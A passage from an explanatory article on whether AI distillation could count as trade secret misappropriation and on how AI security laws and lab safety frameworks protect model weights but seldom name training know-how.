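The distiller's best defence is that reverse engineering is lawful. Anyone may buy a product and study how it works, and a customer who pays for a model's answers could claim to be doing the same. The lab can reply that it sold only controlled access to the model and that its terms of service forbid this use.

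The closest precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), about a company that offered insurance quotes on a public website. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. Each quote was public, but the appeals court held that taking so many by machine could still be improper, because no human could have collected that many. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation.

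The comparison with Compulife works better for the method of collection than for the secret itself. Compulife had a database of insurance rates, and the bot copied a large part of it. A language model generates each answer on request, so a court would first have to decide what the distiller took. The lab might point to its model's learned abilities or, as Toner suggested, to its training data.

The lab would have a stronger case if the company used false accounts, as Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing, because the statute lists misrepresentation among improper means. A company that used its own name and paid the normal price would be harder to sue for misappropriation, though it might still have broken its contract.

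Proof would be difficult here too, because comparing a new model's answers with a rival's can produce much the same traffic as collecting training data, and only the company's internal records would show what it did with the answers. Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and he described using other AIs to validate one's own as standard practice. Tishler also raises the problem of a startup that unknowingly builds on an open-weight model distilled from someone else's. Even if the law eventually covers all this, it would protect what a model can do more than the know-how behind it.

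### What the rules on AI security name

Trade secret law mainly provides remedies after a loss. Newer AI laws and the labs' own safety frameworks are meant to prevent losses, but most of them mention the model but not the methods.

| Rule or framework | Weights | Know-how |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Names unreleased weights | Not named |
| EU Code of Practice | Names unreleased parameters, another word for weights | Not named as an asset to secure |
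| US export controls | A 2025 rule named the weights of the largest closed models, but the government abandoned it | Depends on the subject, recipient and use |
| Anthropic's safety framework | Aims to prevent theft of models | No separate goal |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Covered by security controls | Named in 2023; covered only by general controls in the 2025 revision |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Names theft of weights | Not named |

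SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. The law's list of critical safety incidents does not include the theft of methods. A developer would probably not have to report an intrusion like the one at OpenAI in 2023 solely because methods were stolen.

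The same law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, which matters for an engineer who can't explain a danger without describing a secret method. Federal trade secret law also lets people disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and training a model in a dangerous way may not be illegal. Toner told the Senate that existing whistleblower laws leave most AI whistleblowing unprotected for that reason, and she supported a federal bill to change this. She also said that the information of most public interest, such as test results and safety arguments, overlaps little with the labs' trade secrets.

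The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security chapter sets out protections for unreleased parameters, including checks on people who might gain access to them. General measures such as network security would also protect research code. An introductory recital in the Act is broader and lists "securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" as a way developers could protect a model. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves create duties.

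American export controls cover know-how in some fields. The regulations treat information needed to develop or produce a controlled item as "technology", and sharing it with a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. An engineer may need a licence to explain the design of an advanced chip to a foreign colleague. The list of controlled technology has no entry specifically for methods of training language models, so an engineer can usually explain these methods without a licence, unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted. Published information is generally exempt.

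In January 2025 the Commerce Department added an export control on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. In May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. Even that rule would have let a lab share the method behind a model whose weights it could not export.

Among the labs' frameworks, only OpenAI's December 2023 draft explicitly covers methods. It said that stronger security might mean restricting access to "critical know-how such as algorithmic secrets or model weights". The April 2025 revision describes general controls, such as giving staff only the access their jobs require. These can protect methods as well as models, but they don't show outsiders how well OpenAI guards its methods. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's levels for weights, and Anthropic's defines its security goal in terms of models.

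All these versions predate the insight levels that RAND published in July 2026, so their drafters had no comparable scale for know-how. Writing such a scale into law would still be difficult, because an inspector checking how well a lab protects its know-how would need a list of its most valuable secrets, and that list would itself be worth stealing. For weights, the inspector can ask where the file is stored and who can copy it.
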